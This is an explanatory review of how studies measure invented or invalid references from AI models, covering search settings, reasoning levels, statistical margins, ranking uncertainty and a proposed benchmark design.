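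When no search log is available, dead links provide indirect evidence of whether a model copied its links from search results. A search engine with an old index sometimes returns pages that have since disappeared, and many of those pages have a saved copy. Over half of Claude 3.7 Sonnet's dead links had a saved copy. None of the dead links from four OpenAI search models did, which suggests that those models wrote the addresses themselves instead of copying them from results. These models had only about 20 to 35 dead links each, but the result was the same for all four.

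Rao and colleagues describe their hallucination rates as lower bounds, but the main source of error makes the rates too high. The Wayback Machine has not saved every page, so some links without an archived copy must have worked once. A missing copy therefore does not prove that a particular link never existed.

In their second test, Rao and colleagues checked 168,021 links from three newer models. They classed 4.2% of Gemini 2.5 Pro's links as dead, compared with 8.5% for GPT-5.1 and 9.4% for Claude Sonnet 4.5. However, 18.2% of GPT-5.1's links led to Reddit, which limits automated checks. The researchers checked some of these by hand and counted them all as working. Counting them all as dead would raise GPT-5.1's rate to 26.7%. The true figure is probably close to 8.5%, but GPT-5.1's narrow lead over Claude depends on the assumption that the Reddit links work.

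### What the cited pages contain

A working link can still lead to a poor source, or to one that does not support the answer. Seo, Jeong and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Verified Misguidance* with two systems each from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, xAI and Perplexity. They took 11,200 questions from 28 communities on Stack Exchange, a network of question-and-answer sites, and put each question to all ten systems through the vendors' APIs.

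This study controls its settings better than most. Every system had the same limit on reply length and the same short system prompt, which told it to use its search tool but set no citation style. The study set the temperature to 0 wherever the API allowed it, which it did not for OpenAI's models. All the answers date from 26 March to 9 April 2026, so the systems searched roughly the same web.

Seo and colleagues could retrieve only 58.3% of the 396,670 distinct pages cited. Blocked crawlers and pages that needed scripts to load accounted for 48.6% of the failures, and PDFs and office documents for another 26.1%, so a failed retrieval did not necessarily mean a dead page. Since many scholarly papers are PDFs, the pages the team could assess probably under-represent the sources that matter most for references.

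GPT-4o-mini then judged whether each retrieved page supported the text that cited it and whether the page was a suitable kind of source for the subject. Overall, 30.6% of citations failed the support test and 27.1% failed the suitability test. Vendors ranked very differently on the two tests. Among GPT-5's citations, 42.3% failed on support and 8.0% on suitability, compared with 12.3% and 30.1% for Claude Haiku 4.5.

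The support scores may partly reflect how Seo and colleagues collected citations. Anthropic and Google attach each citation to a block of text. For OpenAI, xAI and Perplexity, the researchers took the two sentences before each citation marker. If only the second sentence relied on the source, the first could make a sound citation look unsupported. This difference could explain some of the gap between GPT-5 and Claude, and checking GPT-5's failures by hand would show how much.

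They attribute 88% to 96% of the variation between systems to the vendor, and mostly to its search system. With only two systems per vendor, a simple calculation on ten averages would assign about 44% to the vendor by chance. The reported figures are well above that, but "vendor" covers the model's training and citation format as well as its search, and a test that uses only native search cannot separate these effects.

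### Native search or one shared tool

Native search is the right choice for measuring what a vendor's customers get, but it doesn't show whether a good score comes from a better index, better queries or more careful copying. Shared search gives every model the same tool, so differences in scores are more likely to come from the models. But it hides any advantage a vendor has in its own search, and a model trained to use its vendor's tool may handle an unfamiliar one badly.

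The choice of tool can matter far more than the choice of vendor. Rao and Callison-Burch describe a 2026 test in which Szeider asked Claude Sonnet 4.5 for references to 104 papers, based on deliberately vague descriptions. With web search, 28.2% of the references were perfect. When Claude searched the DBLP database instead and software exported the chosen record directly, 82.7% were perfect. Every paper came from DBLP, so no reference could fail because the database lacked the paper. Even so, the 54-point gap for one model is far larger than the eight-point gap in perfect references that Rao and Callison-Burch found between three vendors.

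The researchers' own experiment comes closest to comparing native and shared search. They wrote clibib, a program that fetches a paper's record from bibliographic databases, and tested it in two ways. In the first, the model could call clibib during its normal web search. In the second, the researchers' software fetched the record, and the model used it to revise the reference it had already written.

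| Share of details correct | Native search only | Model calls clibib | Software supplies the record |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 81.4% | 86.7% | 92.5% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 80.4% | 84.0% | 87.2% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 88.9% | – | 94.9% |

Supplying the record cut Gemini's lead over GPT-5 from 7.5 points to 2.4, so most of that lead probably came from finding the information. GPT-5's lead over Claude grew from 1.0 point to 5.3, which suggests that Claude made less use of the supplied record than GPT-5 did. Claude corrected only 32% of the details it had first left out.

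Rao and Callison-Burch attribute the second method's better results to separating the search from the revision. Another likely reason is that their algorithm looks up the record using the web address or DOI from the benchmark's data, whereas in the first method the model had to find the identifier itself. This would explain why the second method corrected 57.1% of the details that GPT-5 had taken from the wrong paper, compared with 15.1% for the first. A user who knew only the title would probably gain less from the second method.

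Gemini has no figure in the middle column because Google's API did not allow native search and a researcher's own tool in the same request. Any benchmark that adds a shared tool to native search will face the same obstacle and may have to replace native search for every model.

Several general benchmarks already control how models search. FACTS Search, part of a set of factuality tests from Google, gives every model the same web search tool. AstaBench, from the Allen Institute for AI, gives research agents a common tool for searching scientific papers, with a cutoff date. BrowseComp-Plus replaces the live web with a fixed collection of documents, so researchers can vary the search engine and the model separately. These benchmarks score answers or the papers found rather than the details of a reference, but a citation benchmark could copy their controls.

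A fixed collection also helps in testing references, because researchers know exactly which papers a model could have found. If a model gives the wrong year for a paper in the collection, an outdated search index cannot be the reason. However, a collection that omits publishers' pages, news stories and wrong records is less realistic and makes the task easier than searching the open web.

OpenRouter offers a cheaper approximation because it lets a researcher choose Exa for every model. Exa normally decides how much text to return for each result, so the researcher should also fix the number of characters. Xu and colleagues sent 11,400 requests with search on. At $0.007 per search, one search per request would cost about $80, plus the charge for processing the results. The live web would still change during the test, and each model would still write its own queries.

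A researcher who can afford three runs could test every model with no search, with the shared tool and with native search. The first run measures recall. The second shows how well each model uses sources available to all of them, and the difference between the second and third shows what the vendor's own search adds.

### Why "high" is not one quantity

Reasoning settings have no common unit. Each vendor decides how much reasoning a label such as "high" stands for, and can change it with the next version. At the same label, one model may write 2,000 tokens of reasoning before it answers and another 10,000. There are four obvious ways to match the settings, but each leaves some difference between the models.

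Matching by label is easy and reflects what users choose, but the amount of work may differ several-fold between models. Matching by tokens comes closer to equal work, although models divide text into tokens differently, and a token from a large model takes more computation than one from a small model. Some vendors let the caller choose only a level, so the researcher can measure the tokens but not set them.

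Cost is a useful measure for a reader with a fixed budget, and it can include search fees. But it depends on vendors' prices, so a discount would change the comparison even if the models stayed the same. Time matters to someone waiting for an answer, but it varies with the vendor's hardware and server load.

Suppose that at the "high" setting, model A writes 2,000 reasoning tokens per request, costs 4 cents and takes 20 seconds, while model B writes 10,000 tokens, costs 2 cents and takes 40 seconds. Matching by label would compare these two runs directly. A tester would lower B's setting to match tokens or time, and raise B's or lower A's to match cost. If 12% of A's references and 9% of B's are invalid at "high", B is better at equal cost, provided that more reasoning doesn't make B worse. Someone would have to run B at a lower setting to find out which model is better at equal time.

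A benchmark can run each model at several settings and report the invalid rate, yield, tokens, cost and time for each, instead of choosing one rule for matching settings across models. Readers can then compare vendors at their own budget. If one model has a lower invalid rate than another at every cost, it does not matter exactly how their settings are matched.

A model that reasons more may also search more, so a researcher who wants to measure the effect of reasoning alone has to switch search off or supply the same search results each time. Capping the number of searches doesn't work for every vendor, because OpenRouter can pass a cap to Anthropic's native search tool but not to other vendors' native tools.

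Few tests vary reasoning alone, and the closest are Seo and colleagues' comparisons of paired systems. xAI's Grok 4.1 Fast, run with and without reasoning, differed by at most 2.1 points on each measure. Unsupported citations fell from 34.1% with Perplexity's Sonar to 18.0% with its Sonar Reasoning Pro, but the suitability of the sources barely changed. The two Perplexity systems probably differ in more than reasoning, because the company has also offered a Sonar Pro without reasoning and a Sonar Reasoning that is not Pro.

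Sonar Reasoning Pro also gave half as many citations as Sonar. About 66 of every 100 Sonar citations passed the support test, compared with about 41 of every 50 from Sonar Reasoning Pro. The failure rate nearly halved, but readers received fewer supported citations. A reasoning model asked for ten papers might likewise omit the doubtful ones and return six, which would lower its invalid rate but could also lower its yield.

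These tests used everyday questions and web pages, so they do not show how reasoning affects scholarly references. A researcher could test this by giving one dated version of a model the same two hundred topics at each reasoning setting, with search off, and comparing the invalid rates and yields. Repeating the run with identical search results in the prompt would show whether reasoning improves recall, copying or both.

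## Why published rankings disagree

Xu et al. and Naser both tested DeepSeek V3.1 and Llama 4 Maverick in their 2026 audits, but they disagree on which model is better and by how much.

| Invalid rate | DeepSeek V3.1 | Llama 4 Maverick | DeepSeek's lead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Xu and colleagues | 14.2% | 45.8% | 31.6 points |
| Naser, cutoff at 80 | 28.9% | 33.5% | 4.6 points |
| Naser, cutoff at 65 | 14.0% | 11.8% | −2.2 points |

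The two studies used different tasks and rules, so the similarity between DeepSeek's rates of 14.2% and 14.0% is a coincidence, not a replication. Under the rule that gives DeepSeek 14.0%, Llama's rate is lower than DeepSeek's.

### Tracing the difference

The audits differ in at least five ways, and readers can test some of them with data that the researchers have published.

| | Xu and colleagues | Naser | Can published data test the effect? |
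|---|---|---|---|
| Subjects | 40 fields of computer science | Structural engineering, climate, biomedicine, language processing and AI | Partly, by comparing results on language processing and AI |
| Request | 10, 20 or 30 references related to an example paper | At least eight seminal or recent papers, or five chosen from a list | Partly, if Naser's dataset records the task behind each reference |
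| Checker | Title only; DBLP, Google Scholar, then the web | Title, authors and year; Crossref, OpenAlex and Semantic Scholar | Yes, by running CiteVerifier on Naser's references |
| Access path | OpenRouter | Each model's API | No |
| Search and reasoning | On for half the requests | No search | Yes, from the half with both off |

Search is the easiest explanation to rule out. With search and reasoning off, Xu and colleagues still measured a gap of almost 30 points between DeepSeek (14.7%) and Llama (44.2%).

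The matching rule has a larger effect, but it is probably still too small to explain why the two audits disagree. Lowering Naser's cutoff from 80 to 65 moves the gap by about seven points in Llama's favour, while the gaps in the two audits differ by 27 points. Changing databases could matter more than changing the cutoff, so it would be worth running one checker on both sets of references.

Naser's total probably also includes papers that the models chose from a list, which would narrow the gap between the two models' rates. If each model picked five real papers from each of 606 lists, and all of them passed the check, excluding these papers would raise DeepSeek's rate to about 45% and Llama's to about 53%. That eight-point gap would still be far short of 32 points.

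That leaves the subjects, the wording of the request and the unknown hosts. DeepSeek's rate in the computer science test ranged from 2.6% to 52.5% across fields, so a different mix of subjects could easily move it by 15 points. The wording can matter as much: in Naser's test, asking for recent instead of seminal papers raised the models' rates by 12 to 24 points. Davis and Mahmoud found more invalid references when citation requirements were stricter, and Xu and colleagues, who demanded an exact number, were stricter than Naser, who asked for papers the model was confident exist. The example paper in the prompt could also have helped DeepSeek or hurt Llama.

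A small experiment could separate the effect of the subjects from the effect of the wording. Naser's list has 25 topics in language processing and AI. Sending each topic to both models three times in each format would take 300 requests. If DeepSeek's lead were large in one format and small in the other, the wording would be the main cause.

### Models with similar names

No other model appears in both audits, although some have similar names. Xu and colleagues found an invalid rate of 50.9% for GPT-5, while Naser found 11.4% for GPT-5-mini. Because the models and the audits both differ, these figures don't establish that OpenAI's newer models rarely invent references, or that GPT-5-mini is more than four times as reliable as GPT-5.

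Neither conclusion follows, because GPT-5-mini is a separate, smaller model that was given a different test. Naser left out the largest models and describes his results as applying to small and mid-sized ones. The larger model did better in both families where he tested two sizes (GPT-5-mini over GPT-5-nano, and Llama 4 Maverick over Llama 4 Scout). Two pairs are not much evidence, but they give no reason to expect GPT-5 to do worse than GPT-5-mini on the same test. Most of the 39-point difference probably comes from differences between the tests.

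The figures for Kimi also come from separate studies. Xu and colleagues tested the September 2025 version of K2 (41.9%) and Naser tested K2.5 (47.2%), so the higher figure for K2.5 does not show that the newer model is worse.

Comparing versions within one study avoids this problem, but the result still depends on the rule. Naser reports that OpenAI's rate fell by 33.9 points between GPT-4o-mini and GPT-5-mini, while Anthropic's rose by 8.0 points between Haiku 3.5 and Haiku 4.5. With the cutoff at 65, the fall shrinks to 7.4 points and the rise to 3.6. He suggests that changes in safety training or training data may have made Haiku worse, but acknowledges that his data cannot show whether they did. The comparison covers one pair of small models from each vendor, so it also cannot show that one vendor is generally improving and the other is not.

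### Averages that change the order

A single study can also produce more than one ranking, depending on which results the researchers average. In Xu and colleagues' combined table, GPT-5 ranks behind Llama, with a rate of 50.9% compared with 45.8% (lower is better). With search and reasoning off, GPT-5 is slightly ahead, at 42.5% compared with 44.2%. It falls behind in the combined table because its rate was 59.0% with both search and reasoning on, compared with 47.5% for Llama.

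The first half of the test is the relevant half for readers who plan to use these models without search, and the two models are effectively tied on it. The 1.7-point lead is well within the margin of error for the difference, which is nearly five points if each reply counts as one observation.

The combined rate also depends on how many references each half contributed:

combined rate = *w* × rate with both off + (1 − *w*) × rate with both on

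Here *w* is the share of references from the half with both switches off. It is close to one half for most models, but about 85% for ByteDance's UI-TARS ("Seed"), which seldom returned a readable list with the switches on. Seed's combined rate is therefore 78.6%, just ahead of Grok's 80.0%. If both halves had equal weight, the rate would be 85.1%, and Seed would fall behind Grok.

Averages over groups of vendors have the same weakness. Naser compares models by whether their weights can be downloaded and by where their developers are based. His averages count every reference equally, so a model that returns many references affects the average more than one that returns few. The last two columns of the table are recalculated from his counts.

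| Group | Each reference equal, cutoff 80 | Each model equal, cutoff 80 | Each reference equal, cutoff 65 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Downloadable weights (5 models) | 41.3% | 41.5% | 16.9% |
| Closed weights (5) | 42.3% | 37.1% | 18.0% |
| US developers (7) | 42.1% | 38.4% | 16.9% |
| Chinese developers (2) | 37.0% | 38.0% | 18.4% |

Closed models do slightly worse than open ones when every reference counts equally, but four points better when every model counts equally. This is because the two GPT-5 models have the lowest rates and returned the fewest references. The Chinese developers' five-point lead almost disappears when every model counts equally, and reverses at the lower cutoff. The recalculation supports Naser, who considers the difference between open and closed models negligible and urges caution about the geographic one.

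Pooling may also explain the success of a filter that he recommends. Among titles that only one model gave, 16.5% matched a real paper, compared with 95.6% of titles that three or more models gave. Among titles that a model gave only once, 28.6% were real, compared with 88.9% of those it repeated across runs. If these figures include the task in which every model chose from the same lists of real papers, much of the agreement comes from the lists. The filter might still work for references that models recall from memory, but it could be considerably less accurate.

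### References that fail together

Margins of error are supposed to show which differences could be due to chance. They are hard to compare across the two audits because the researchers made opposite assumptions about the references in a single reply.

Suppose a researcher asks for ten papers on a subject the model hardly knows. If the first reference is invented, the other nine probably are too. Ten references from this reply therefore reveal less about the model than ten references from ten replies on different subjects. Statisticians call this clustering, and measure its cost with the design effect:

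design effect = 1 + (*m* − 1)ρ

Here *m* is the number of references per reply, and ρ measures how alike they are. When ρ is 0, references in the same reply are no more alike than references from different replies, and when ρ is 1, the references in a reply are either all valid or all invalid. The margin of error is multiplied by the square root of the design effect.

Naser gives a rate of 11.4% for GPT-5-mini, with a 95% interval from 10.4% to 12.5%. Treating all 3,555 references as independent reproduces that interval, so Naser evidently did not adjust for clustering.

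How much wider the interval should be depends partly on the number of replies. Naser mentions 303 prompts per model, which would mean about 12 references in each of GPT-5-mini's replies. With an assumed ρ of 0.2, the design effect would be 3.2 and the interval about 1.8 times as wide, from 9.6% to 13.3%. But he also reports 15,150 replies in total, which leaves 1,212 per model after excluding the control, in which the models cited nothing. At that number, each GPT-5-mini reply has about three references, and the same ρ makes the interval only 1.2 times as wide, from 10.2% to 12.7%. The second calculation is more likely to be right because it uses the actual number of replies.

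Naser asked about each of his 101 topics several times, so replies on the same topic can be alike too. GPT-5-mini gave about 35 references per topic. If ρ is 0.1 among references on the same topic, the interval is 2.1 times as wide as the published one. Both values of ρ are guesses, but anyone with the dataset could estimate the true values.

Xu and colleagues took the opposite approach and appear to have counted each reply as one observation. Their margin for DeepSeek is 1.65 points, which matches a calculation based on its roughly 1,719 readable replies. Treating its 27,973 references as independent would give a margin of only 0.41. The per-reply calculation also reproduces their margins for Claude Sonnet 4 (1.93) and Seed (2.74). It effectively assumes that references within a reply are perfectly correlated (ρ = 1), which is cautious. However, it still treats the 44 replies in each field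 as independent, so it doesn't show how much the rates might change with different fields or example papers.

As a result, Naser's margin of about one point for GPT-5-mini looks more precise than Xu and colleagues' margin for DeepSeek, even though it is based on one-eighth as many references.

Errors also cluster within a single reference. When Rao and Callison-Burch checked nine details in each record, the venue and DOI were also wrong in 74% to 91% of cases where the author, year or entry type was wrong. A study that counts details instead of papers can have thousands of observations and still provide little evidence of how a model would do on different papers.

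### Comparing models on the same prompts

Some prompts are hard for every model. If two models receive the same prompts, a researcher can compare their results on each one, which largely cancels out the effect of prompt difficulty. This paired comparison can detect smaller differences between models than a comparison of two separate averages.

Rao and Callison-Burch had this kind of data, because they asked three models for the records of the same 931 papers. GPT-5 got 46.1% of the records entirely right, Claude Sonnet 4.6 got 53.0% and Gemini 3 Flash got 53.6%. They compared each pair with McNemar's test, which ignores the papers on which both models succeed or both fail. If *b* is the number of papers that only the first model gets right, and *c* the number that only the second does, the test statistic is

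(*b* − *c*)² ÷ (*b* + *c*)

A large value is unlikely if the models are equally good. The p-value is the probability that equally good models would produce a result at least this extreme.

The published p-values are 0.048 for GPT-5 against Gemini, 0.054 for GPT-5 against Claude and 0.77 for Claude against Gemini. The first two are inconsistent with the reported percentages. Gemini got about 70 more records right than GPT-5, and the two cannot have disagreed on more than 931 papers, so the p-value should be at most about 0.02. If the two models' successes were independent, they would disagree on about 470 papers, and the p-value would be about 0.001. The true value is probably even smaller, because the models tend to succeed on the same papers and so disagree less often. A similar calculation for GPT-5 and Claude gives about 0.003. GPT-5's disadvantage is therefore probably real, although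 the published p-values make the evidence look weak.

Their test of individual details has the opposite problem. They report that every difference between models is significant at the 0.001 level, including the one-point gap between GPT-5 (81.4%) and Claude (80.4%). Their intervals for each group of papers, which account for clustering, imply margins of about 1.6 and 1.9 points for these two averages. A one-point gap could be that significant only if the two models' scores were almost perfectly correlated across papers. The test probably treated details from the same paper as independent.

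Repeating each prompt helps to measure how much a model's answers vary by chance, but it doesn't replace a larger set of topics. With *T* topics and *R* runs of each,

variance of the average rate = (variance between topics ÷ *T*) + (variance between runs ÷ *TR*)

Repeating each topic reduces only the error from variation between runs. Suppose a model's rate varies with a standard deviation of 20 points between topics and 10 points between runs on one topic. With 100 topics and one run each, the standard error is 2.2 points. Running each topic three times lowers it only to 2.1, but using the same 300 requests on 300 different topics lowers it to 1.3. Xu and colleagues have many replies for each of forty fields, so adding topics would probably have improved their estimates more than adding replies.

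### Ranges instead of single ranks

Thirteen models make 78 pairs. If all the models were equally good, testing each pair at the usual 5% level would still produce about four "significant" differences by chance. The simplest remedy, the Bonferroni correction, divides the 5% by the number of comparisons. Rao and Callison-Burch's study compares three pairs, so its threshold becomes 1.7%. None of the study's published McNemar results meets that threshold, but both recalculated results for GPT-5 do.

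A researcher can use the same correction to find which places in a ranking are secure. The table shows the results for the combined rates of Xu and colleagues, based on their published margins. A model gets its best possible rank if only the clearly better models place above it, and its worst possible rank if every other model that is not clearly worse places above it.

| Model | Invalid rate | Published rank | Range of ranks |
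|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-Chat-V3.1 | 14.2% | 1 | 1 |
| GLM-4.5 | 21.3% | 2 | 2–4 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 21.8% | 3 | 2–4 |
| Qwen3-Max | 23.5% | 4 | 2–4 |
| Kimi-K2-0905 | 41.9% | 5 | 5–6 |
| Llama-4-Maverick | 45.8% | 6 | 5–7 |
| GPT-5 | 50.9% | 7 | 6–7 |
| Gemini-2.5-Pro | 59.5% | 8 | 8 |
| ERNIE-4.5-21B-A3B | 71.9% | 9 | 9 |
| UI-TARS-1.5-7B ("Seed") | 78.6% | 10 | 10–11 |
| Grok-4-Fast | 80.0% | 11 | 10–11 |
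| Phi-4 | 87.5% | 12 | 12 |
| Hunyuan-A13B-Instruct | 94.9% | 13 | 13 |

DeepSeek clearly ranks first on this test, but these rates are not a sound basis for choosing between GLM, Claude and Qwen. Llama and GPT-5 are not clearly different even in the combined table.

Naser's narrow confidence intervals make his ranking look more secure than it is. Only 4.1 points separate fifth place from ninth. If clustering doubles his margins of error, those five models become statistically indistinguishable after correcting for 45 pairwise comparisons. DeepSeek's 4.6-point lead over Llama would also fall just short of statistical significance, so part of the disagreement between the two audits may be noise.

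A researcher with the individual results could do better by resampling. They would draw a new set of topics at random from the original ones, allowing repeats, and rank the models on that set. After a few thousand draws, the middle 95% of a model's ranks gives its range. This keeps the comparison paired, because each draw uses the same topics for every model. It also accounts for clustering within topics, but not for a faulty checker or an unusual prompt, which would affect every draw.

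### What OpenAI reports about its own models

A vendor can test its models on its users' prompts, which outside researchers cannot see. It may publish the results in a system card, a document that describes a model's tests and risks. OpenAI's cards from August and September 2026 report on factual errors, but their sections on hallucination give no separate figure for references.

OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 — August Updates* (2026) reports tests of two ChatGPT models, GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-5.6 Luna, on three sets of difficult prompts: one typical of ChatGPT conversations that rely heavily on facts, one from conversations in which users had flagged an error, and one of medical, legal and financial questions. A language model with web access checked the answers for errors. OpenAI reports the share of claims that were wrong and the share of answers with at least one error. Sol's factual error rates were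 roughly 60% lower than GPT-5.5 Instant's on all three sets. Luna's were more than 60% lower on the medical, legal and financial questions and about 30% lower on the other two sets.

OpenAI ran its safety evaluations at the lowest reasoning settings available in ChatGPT, to reflect how most people use it. In the section on hallucination, OpenAI doesn't state whether the models could search, which matters greatly for references. The name is also ambiguous, because users of Codex, OpenAI's coding tool, still had the July versions of Sol and Luna.

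OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports results only on conversations in which users had flagged an error. Astra made substantially fewer errors than GPT-5.6 Sol and was less likely to repeat the flagged error, especially at low reasoning settings. OpenAI cautions that the error rates are much higher than in ordinary use because it chose difficult cases.

That selection could also exaggerate the improvement. Users flagged these conversations because an earlier OpenAI model had made a mistake. If Sol made some of those mistakes, even an equally good model would probably do better than Sol on this test, because some questions were chosen for Sol's failures. Using the same prompts to compare vendors would likewise be unfair to OpenAI, since nobody chose them for the mistakes of Claude or Gemini.

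Another test in the Astra card is more relevant to invented references. OpenAI gave its models tasks that normally require search, made the search tool unavailable, and counted how often the final answer did not mention this. At the highest reasoning setting, GPT-5.6 Sol left it out ten times as often as Astra. Users have a reason to check the references if the answer mentions that search was unavailable, but the test does not measure whether the references are real.

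A vendor's figures can differ widely from a citation benchmark's. OpenAI's older chart for the first GPT-5 models, *Factuality on ChatGPT Production Traffic (Browsing Enabled)*, gives an error rate of 4.5% of claims for gpt-5-thinking and 12.7% for the earlier o3. In Xu and colleagues' test, about half of GPT-5's references were invalid.

Both results can be right, because OpenAI counted claims of every kind in ordinary conversations, and few of those are likely to be scholarly references. If one claim in a hundred were a reference, and half of the references were invalid, the invalid ones would add only half a percentage point to the overall error rate. A low rate of factual errors is therefore very weak evidence that a model's references are valid.

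The chart includes a useful check that many citation studies lack, the number of correct claims per answer. This was 7.2 for gpt-5-thinking and 7.7 for o3, so the newer model's lower error rate came mostly from making fewer false claims, though it also made slightly fewer true ones.

Outsiders cannot reproduce these hallucination figures because the prompts come from private conversations. HealthBench, a test of answers to health questions that OpenAI also uses, is public. On September 22, OpenAI revised Astra's HealthBench scores because it had misconfigured the original evaluation. Researchers with access to Astra can rerun that test, but only OpenAI could find a similar mistake in its hallucination results.

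## What a fair comparison holds equal

Honest researchers can disagree about how to compare models fairly. They may give every model identical settings, test each product as its vendor ships it, or look for the settings that suit each model best. There is a good case for each approach, and the choice can change which model ranks first.

### Equal settings for every model

As in any controlled experiment, if the prompt, search tool, length limit and checker are the same for every model, any difference in the results should come from the models. No vendor gains from a better search index, and anyone with the script can repeat the test. The case for equal settings depends on readers wanting to compare models rather than products, and on each setting meaning the same thing for every model.

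Xu and colleagues chose this standard, sending every model the same prompts through the same aggregator. They describe fixed-size lists as a way to ensure a fair comparison. They caution that their rates are a controlled baseline, not an estimate of how often people encounter invalid references when they cite papers while writing.

The second assumption often fails, as the settings listed in *An evidence-traceable benchmark of clinical reasoning in large language models* (2026) show. The temperature setting has no effect on DeepSeek-V4-Pro when its thinking mode is on. Doubao-Seed-2.1-Pro does not support two settings that discourage repetition, and the vendor of Qwen3.8-Max does not document its default temperature. By default, DeepSeek and Doubao reason at "high" effort and Qwen at "extra high".

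Using one interface for every model can still leave test conditions unequal. *Evaluating Large Language Models on Iranian Doctoral Entrance Exams* (2026) tested models from four vendors in October 2025 by choosing each from a menu in Perplexity, a search product. Questions were submitted to every model in the same way, but Perplexity did not show the model version, temperature or system prompt. The study also left web retrieval on, so some models may have looked up answers while others did not.

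The main objection to equal settings is that they may disable something a vendor built the model to use, such as its own search tool. But some users face the same restriction. For example, a university library that connects a model to its own catalogue cannot use any vendor's search, so it needs to know which model works best with an unfamiliar tool. The results are much weaker evidence of how the models perform with their own tools.

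### Each vendor's defaults

Testing products with their default settings shows what people get if they leave the settings alone, as many probably do. Vendors can hardly object, because they chose those settings. Under this standard, the vendor is responsible for the whole product, including its search and hidden instructions.

Seo and colleagues came close to this standard. They used a neutral system prompt, so each model cited in its default way. But they ran the models through APIs, so they tested the defaults that developers get rather than those in the apps.

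The objection to testing default settings is that they mix the model's effects with those of the rest of the product. If one app returns fewer fabricated references than another, the cause could be the model, the search index or a hidden instruction to keep lists short. The default can also change with the question. Pu and colleagues tested Health in ChatGPT, a mode that turns on when ChatGPT detects a personal health question. They selected it manually for all 50 questions, but it activated for only 42. The other eight concerned someone else's health.

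A person choosing an app gets the model and the rest of the app together and cannot buy them separately, so a test meant for that person should cover the whole app. A researcher who tests ChatGPT should therefore report the result, with the subscription plan and date, as a result for ChatGPT and not for the model alone.

### Each vendor's best configuration

A poor result may only mean that the researcher set the model up badly. Testing each model in its best configuration reduces that risk, which matters most when the researcher wants to know what a model can do. A single setup in which a model cites reliably is enough to show that it can, even if it failed in many careless setups. Testing this way assumes that readers can afford the same setup and that the researcher tried equally hard with every model.

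*When Counterbalancing Hides the Bias* (2026) compares models at the highest reasoning condition available for each. The Epoch Capabilities Index, a general measure of model ability, similarly uses each model's best score across settings on each benchmark, as Gringras and Salahshoor explain in *Frontier Lag* (2026).

The objection is that this standard rewards spending and tuning, and that some of the reward is luck. Suppose all of a model's configurations are equally good and each measured rate has a standard error of two points. On average, the best of ten results will look about three points better than the model really is, and the best of two about one point better. A researcher who tries ten configurations of one model and two of another therefore gives the first a lead of about two points by chance.

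To compare models fairly, researchers can try the same number of configurations for each model, within the same budget. They should choose each model's best configuration using one set of topics, then test it once on a different set. They should also report what that configuration cost, because some readers may not be able to afford it.

### Why no standard suits every reader

| Standard | Question it answers | Who needs the answer |
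|---|---|---|
| Equal settings | Which model does best when everything around it is the same? | A library adding a model to its own search system |
| Vendor defaults | Which product gives its users the soundest references? | A student choosing an app |
| Best configuration | How good can each model's references be at a stated cost? | A company building a literature review service |

Suppose model A does better with a shared search tool, but model B's app returns better references because its vendor has a better index. The library should choose A and the student should choose B. A single ranking would mislead one of them, and an average of the two results would describe a setup that neither uses.

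Researchers should choose the standard before they see results, or they could pick the one that favours the model they prefer. In *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*, NIST, the US standards agency, invited comments until March 31, 2026, on a draft guide to benchmark testing. According to Princeton University's *Comment on NIST AI 800-2 Initial Public Draft* (2026), the draft covers three stages: setting objectives and selecting benchmarks, running the tests, and reporting the results. Researchers should choose the standard during the first stage.

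### A design with four conditions

Researchers can serve several kinds of reader if they report several results. Suppose they test one current model from each of six vendors on 200 topics, with three runs of each topic under four conditions.

| Condition | Search | Access path | Standard |
|---|---|---|---|
| No search | Off | Vendor API | Equal settings |
| Shared search | The same tool for every model | Vendor API | Equal settings |
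| Native search | The vendor's own | Vendor API | Defaults that developers meet |
| Chat interface | Whatever the product does | Website or app | Defaults that users meet |

This makes 6 × 200 × 3 × 4 = 14,400 replies and, at ten references each, up to 144,000 references to check. The design leaves out the best-configuration standard, which would need a tuning budget and a separate set of topics.

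The 200 topics come from ten fields. Half of the requests ask for papers from 2010 to 2020, and half for papers published since January 2025. Within each field and period, half of the topics have a heavily cited literature and half have a little-cited one. That gives 40 groups of five topics.

The researchers sort topics by the median citation count of each topic's papers in OpenAlex from the requested period. They compare topics only within the same field and period, because recent papers have had less time to be cited. They drop any topic with fewer than 30 papers, so that a list of ten is always possible.

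The prompt asks for ten papers on the topic from the stated period, or fewer if the model cannot identify ten.

Running 600 topics once would give a more precise average than running 200 topics three times, but the repeats provide a baseline for judging how much the app's sources differ from the API's.

Xu and colleagues paid about 3.5 cents per request. At that price, the 10,800 API replies would cost about $380, though current models with search and reasoning could cost several times as much.

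### A smaller sample for the chat interface

Only a quarter of the replies come from the chat interface, but collecting that quarter takes most of the work. If a person needs five minutes to open a new chat, enter the request, wait and save the page, 3,600 replies will take 300 hours. Software running at the pace Wang and colleagues set for theirs, 150 questions every three hours, would take 72 hours to test the products one after another. They also paused for two hours whenever they hit a rate limit.

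The researchers can instead draw two topics at random from each of the 40 groups and run these 80 topics once in every app. They then repeat one topic from each group to get the baseline. This takes 120 replies per system, or 720 in all, and about 60 hours by hand. The whole test shrinks to 11,520 replies and at most 115,200 references.

Testing 80 topics instead of all 200 reduces precision. If the difference in invalid rate between a vendor's app and its API varies across topics with a standard deviation of 20 points, one run per topic gives a margin of error for one system of about 4.4 points with 80 topics and 2.8 points with 200. With 80 topics, Wang and colleagues' average gap of 3.4 points would be too small to detect for a single system. Averaging over six systems with independent errors lowers the margin to about 1.8 points, so the small sample would be enough to detect a general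 gap but not to rank apps that are close together.

The API results can make the estimate for each app more precise:

estimated app rate = API rate on all 200 topics + (app rate − API rate on the 80 shared topics)

This works better than using the app's 80 topics alone if topics that are hard through the API are also hard in the app. If results vary equally across topics in the API and the app, the correlation between the two sets of results has to be above roughly 0.5.

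### What each pair of conditions shows

Comparing two conditions for the same system isolates a different part of it.

| Conditions compared | What the difference measures | What remains unknown |
|---|---|---|
| No search and shared search | How much the shared tool improves on recall | Whether another tool would help more |
| No search and native search | How much the vendor's search improves on recall | Whether another engine would do as well |
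| Shared search and native search | What the vendor's search adds to or takes from the shared tool's result | Whether the cause is the index or the model's familiarity with its own tool |
| Native search and chat interface | The combined effect of everything the product adds or changes | Which part of the product is responsible, and whether the model version is the same |
| No search and chat interface | How the app's references compare with recall through the API | How much of the difference comes from search |
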